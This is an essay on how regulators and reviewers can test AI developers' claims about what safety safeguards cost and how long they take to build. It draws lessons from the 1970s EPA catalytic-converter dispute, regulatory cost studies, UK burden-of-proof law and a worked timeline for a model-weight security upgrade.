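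This is good evidence of what a company can promise, but weak evidence of what the promises cost to keep. The researchers graded only documents, recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and didn't estimate costs. Costs also add up across practices, so if three companies have each adopted a different $30 million safeguard, that doesn't show that any of them could pay for all three.

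The 51% score is most persuasive as evidence of feasibility where the practices cost little. In risk governance, the imaginary company would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Much of that gap comes from measures that companies in other industries routinely take, such as appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors. In risk analysis and evaluation, the imaginary company would score only 28%, so a company that copied its peers would still fall far short of what the researchers wanted.

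Anthropic's policy includes a peer comparison in a clause headed "General upleveling". The clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own at reducing the main risks, and if Anthropic can adopt the safeguard "at comparable (or lower) effort or cost". Anthropic will then make a "significant effort" to match or beat the competitor's performance, but it won't necessarily delay a model while it does so.

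The clause compares Anthropic's cost with the rival's, not with the harm the safeguard would prevent. Suppose a rival spent $20 million on a safeguard that prevents $500 million in expected harm, and Anthropic would have to spend $60 million because its systems are set up differently. Every legal test that weighs cost against risk would require the safeguard, but Anthropic could reasonably say that three times the rival's cost isn't comparable.

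Anthropic doesn't define "comparable". In its automated research threshold, a cost up to five times that of human researchers counts as competitive. By that measure, $60 million is comparable to $20 million, though a stricter reader might accept no more than $30 million.

To apply the clause, Anthropic also needs to know what its rival spent, which the rival has good reason to keep secret. If a rival published a detailed account of an excellent safeguard but left out the cost, Anthropic might have no duty to act. It would be better to presume that the cost is comparable unless Anthropic can show otherwise. This would usually be fair, because a company that copies a proven design can avoid paying for the first company's failed attempts.

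The clause also applies only to safeguards that a competitor has "implemented". If researchers demonstrate a much better safeguard but no competitor implements it, the clause does not require Anthropic to match it.

### Suppliers and engineers

Companies that sell safeguards can estimate the price of those safeguards without help from the developer. They usually want the sale, so a reviewer should expect them to be optimistic and take particular notice when they aren't. In 1973 the carmakers warned that rushing to fit catalysts to every car could halt production. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might well have discounted this warning if it had come only from the carmakers, given their obvious interest. But one maker of catalyst components gave the same warning "in the strongest terms", and another agreed less emphatically. He gave their evidence weight because both stood to lose money from a delay.

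A reviewer could ask suppliers for quotes on secure hardware, building work at data centres, or security testing by hired hackers. Each supplier would need a specification, which the reviewer could write with outside engineers. Quotes work poorly for safeguards that developers build themselves, such as filters trained on their own data. Some suppliers also aren't independent of the developer. Amazon and Google, for example, sell computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it.

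A quote also covers only what the supplier sells. The catalyst itself accounted for about $57 of a car's price. The Academy estimated that a car with single-catalyst controls would cost its driver about $225 a year more than a 1970 car over the first five years, largely because it would burn more fuel. It put the difference at about $70 a year for a car with an engine like Honda's. An AI filter similarly uses computing power on every request, which may cost far more over a model's life than building the filter did.

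Engineering studies like the Academy's can include these running costs. The Academy had panels of consultants on subjects such as catalysts and manufacturing, and it gathered information from many companies, so no single carmaker controlled what it learned about the technology. The study's main weakness was that new developments could readily overtake its conclusions, as the Academy warned, and they soon did. In May 1972, no test car had completed 50,000 miles, but by the following spring six of GM's latest cars had, and three of them met the limits at the end.

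AI changes faster than car engines did, so a year-long study may describe safeguards for models that nobody uses any more. A standing panel that updates a short list of estimates every few months would be more useful than one large report. The panel could estimate the cost of meeting RAND's security levels, which Anthropic cites in its policy.

### Government tests

Government laboratories can test a safeguard directly if someone has built one and will lend it. In September 1973 the EPA asked to borrow a Honda Civic to compare its engine with other designs, according to the EPA's *Evaluation of two Honda automobiles*. Honda had good reason to cooperate because it hoped to license the engine to other carmakers. A company that says a safeguard is impossible will not have a working version for a laboratory to test.

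Officials can still examine the company's own test results. Chrysler claimed that up to 40% of catalysts failed in its tests. The EPA found that Chrysler's test cycles strained the parts so much that they broke about ten times as often as in normal driving. Chrysler pictured one catalyst, much of which had melted, as a dramatic failure, but it still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide. An AI developer could similarly exaggerate by reporting that a filter "fails" on 10% of legitimate requests when most of those failures are two-second delays.

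AI offers an option that the EPA didn't have. A government laboratory could take a model whose weights anyone can download, build a misuse filter for it, and measure how much computing power the filter uses and how many legitimate requests it blocks. This estimate would be independent of the leading developers. It might not hold for a larger model with hundreds of millions of users, so the laboratory would have to test models of several sizes and see whether both measurements grow predictably.

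### Checking old forecasts

When a company or regulator has made many forecasts, a reviewer can find out how wrong they usually are and adjust the next one. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later findings for 28 rules, most of them American environmental and workplace regulations. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. For the rest, it was roughly accurate or hard to classify.

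This is weaker evidence that people exaggerate the cost of safety than it seems. For rules from the EPA and the workplace safety agency OSHA, forecasts of cost per unit, such as per tonne of pollution removed, were often accurate, and the errors were about as likely to be too low as too high. Total costs came out lower than forecast mainly because the rules achieved less than expected. Suppose an agency correctly predicts that a filter will cost $1 million but expects 100 factories to install one, and only 60 do. The total is then $60 million instead of $100 million.

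The study also can't show how much companies exaggerate, because most of the forecasts came from the agencies. It covers only rules that somebody later examined, which may not be typical. However, forecasts of unit cost were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives and let companies find the cheapest method, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason. An AI developer's promise that specifies a result and leaves the method open may likewise turn out cheaper than predicted.

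AI developers are only starting to build a record of this kind. Anthropic must discuss any missed Roadmap goals in its Risk Reports, so after a few years a reviewer could compare its forecasts with its results. The reviewer would have to check what the company delivered as well as when, because a company can count a goal as broadly achieved when part of the work is unfinished, as Anthropic did with its security prototype.

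Comparing a developer's forecasts with outcomes can't test the most important claims, where the developer says a safeguard is impossible and never tries to build it. In those cases there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

### Secrecy, antitrust and outsiders' mistakes

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so even a complete survey of peers would give a reviewer few figures, and most of those are secret. Anthropic's external reviewers are not allowed to disclose confidential details, including a model's cost and size. A reviewer might know exactly what a safeguard costs but be unable to tell another reviewer who is examining a rival's claim that the same safeguard is unaffordable.

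Developers could pool their cost data, but antitrust law makes this risky. Competitors who know one another's current costs can more easily coordinate their prices, or agree that none of them will pay for an expensive safeguard. In guidance for health care that they withdrew in 2023, American antitrust agencies said they would not normally challenge surveys of prices and costs that met certain conditions. An independent body had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine figures from at least five companies, none with more than a quarter of the weight.

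AI developers would have struggled to meet those conditions anyway. If three companies publish only that they spent an average of $40 million on a safeguard, the one that spent $30 million can work out that the other two spent $90 million in total. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by demanding each company's figures separately and publishing a broad range. The companies would then have made no agreement with one another, and none would see a rival's figure.

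Outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong, sometimes in the developer's favor. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Suppose a reviewer believes that a training run used $300 million of computing when it used $100 million. If monitoring needs 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, the reviewer will expect it to cost $60 million instead of $20 million, and may excuse a developer for not doing monitoring it could easily have afforded.

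Kaplan's correction also came from a developer, and outsiders can't confirm it without the training records. An independent estimate is therefore most useful when it gives a range and lists its assumptions, so that a developer who disputes it has to show which assumption is wrong.

### Who has to prove it?

Even a careful reviewer will often be unsure whether a safeguard was feasible. The outcome then depends on which side has the burden of proof, because that side loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

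In the car case, the D.C. Circuit divided the burden of proof between the manufacturers and the EPA. The manufacturers had to make their case first, because they held the data on their own cars. They only had to show that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable, and the court thought their test results showed this. The EPA relied on a prediction to overcome those results, so it had to show that its prediction method was reliable.

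The court found that the EPA had not done this. For Ford, the agency assumed that emissions would fall by about 20% between 4,000 and 50,000 miles, whereas the Academy had assumed that they would rise to two and a half times their earlier level. A car that emitted 0.2 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would emit 0.16 grams at 50,000 miles on the EPA's assumption and pass comfortably, but 0.5 grams on the Academy's and fail. GM had done little testing with the best type of catalyst, so the EPA took the emissions of GM cars without one and calculated how much a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would reduce them. The prediction for the three largest manufacturers rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car, and the agency gave no margin of error.

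An AI reviewer could easily repeat the GM mistake by assuming that a filter would cost one developer the same as it cost another. The court didn't forbid this kind of reasoning. It accepted that the EPA could predict improvements in the time left before production if it gave sound reasons for its assumptions.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could evaluate this sort of engineering at all. He wanted the EPA to let the companies challenge its assumptions before deciding. The same procedure would suit AI well. A reviewer could send the developer a draft estimate, require a written reply to each assumption, and publish as much of the exchange as secrecy allows.

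British law puts more of the burden on the company. Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies when a defendant is charged with failing to do what was practicable or reasonably practicable. Once the prosecution proves that the defendant exposed people to a risk, the defendant must prove that doing more was not practicable, or not reasonably practicable. A further precaution is not reasonably practicable if it would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. The defendant has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the prosecution must meet.

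Section 40 of the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything. In R v Davies (2002), the Court of Appeal decided that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the accused knows what precautions it considered and why it rejected them. An AI developer has the same knowledge of its own decisions. A developer that expected to carry this burden would have a strong reason to record its options and get price quotes before deciding.

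The rule shifts the burden of proof, which decides who loses when evidence is missing, but it doesn't give the court any new evidence. A company with a large legal team can submit extensive estimates of its own, and someone still has to check them against independent figures. California's SB 53 doesn't shift the burden, so the state would normally have to prove that a developer had broken its framework.

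Which side should carry the burden depends partly on which mistake would be worse. The D.C. Circuit thought that wrongly refusing the carmakers an extra year could do grave economic damage, while wrongly granting it would add only a little pollution, so it was cautious about relying on the EPA's prediction. For a dangerous AI model, wrongly excusing the developer may be the worse mistake. Suppose that wrongly demanding a safeguard would waste $30 million, and wrongly excusing the developer would cost the public $90 million in expected harm. If there is a 75% chance that the safeguard is infeasible, demanding it and excusing the developer each carry an expected loss of $22.5 million. A reviewer should therefore demand the safeguard unless that chance is above 75%.

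The court also worried that relaxing the rules late would hurt companies that had worked to meet them. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM on catalysts. If the EPA refused an extension and then relaxed the limits at the last minute because GM couldn't meet them, Ford would be left with more expensive cars that drove less well. Similarly, if an AI regulator demanded a safeguard and later waived it for the companies that were behind, it would penalise the developer that had built the safeguard and give the others a reason to wait.

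### A claim of 18 months

Suppose a developer says it needs 18 months for a security upgrade that would prevent any single employee from copying its model weights, but the model that requires the upgrade is due in 12 months. All the figures in this example are invented.

The reviewer asks the developer to divide the work into tasks and has two outside security engineers check the list for missing or unnecessary tasks. The reviewer then estimates each task without using the developer's figures.

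| Task | Developer's estimate (months) | Reviewer's range (months) | Reviewer's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the system | 2 | 1–2 | The two outside engineers |
| Order and receive hardware | 6 | 4–7 | Quotes from three suppliers |
| Write the access software | 5 | 3–6 | A rival's published account, checked by the engineers |
| Install it and move the weights | 3 | 2–4 | A data-centre contractor |
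| Test it with hired attackers and repair it | 2 | 2–3 | Records of similar tests elsewhere |

The developer reached 18 months by adding up the five tasks as if each could start only after the previous one finished. But programmers can write the software while the company waits for the hardware. If those two tasks overlap, the total falls to 13 months, even if the reviewer accepts the developer's estimate for every task.

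With the same overlap between tasks, the reviewer's lowest figures come to 9 months and the highest to 16. This range is deliberately wide, since the tasks are unlikely to all go well or all go badly. As a separate check, the reviewer looks at the developer's last four security projects. The developer forecast 40 months for them in total and finished in 32. If it has overestimated by the same proportion this time, its 18-month estimate becomes a little over 14 months, which is inside the range.

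The developer might reply that the tasks can't overlap because the same four engineers have to handle both the hardware and the software. That is a fair point, but the developer could pay contractors to write the software, so the constraint is money rather than time. If the reviewer gets a quote of $2 million for that work, the question is whether that is too much to pay to finish five months sooner.

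The reviewer still can't say whether the upgrade will be ready in 12 months, because 12 is well inside the range of 9 to 16. On this evidence, the developer is excused if the reviewer has to prove that the deadline is feasible, but not if the developer has to prove that it isn't, as it would under a rule like section 40.

Both sides can learn more before the year is over. If the design, hardware and software are all finished by the end of the fifth month, four to seven months of work remain, and the upgrade should be ready in time. If the hardware doesn't arrive until the end of the ninth month, the upgrade can't be finished before the end of the thirteenth. The developer would then know three months before the planned release that it had to restrict the model or delay it.
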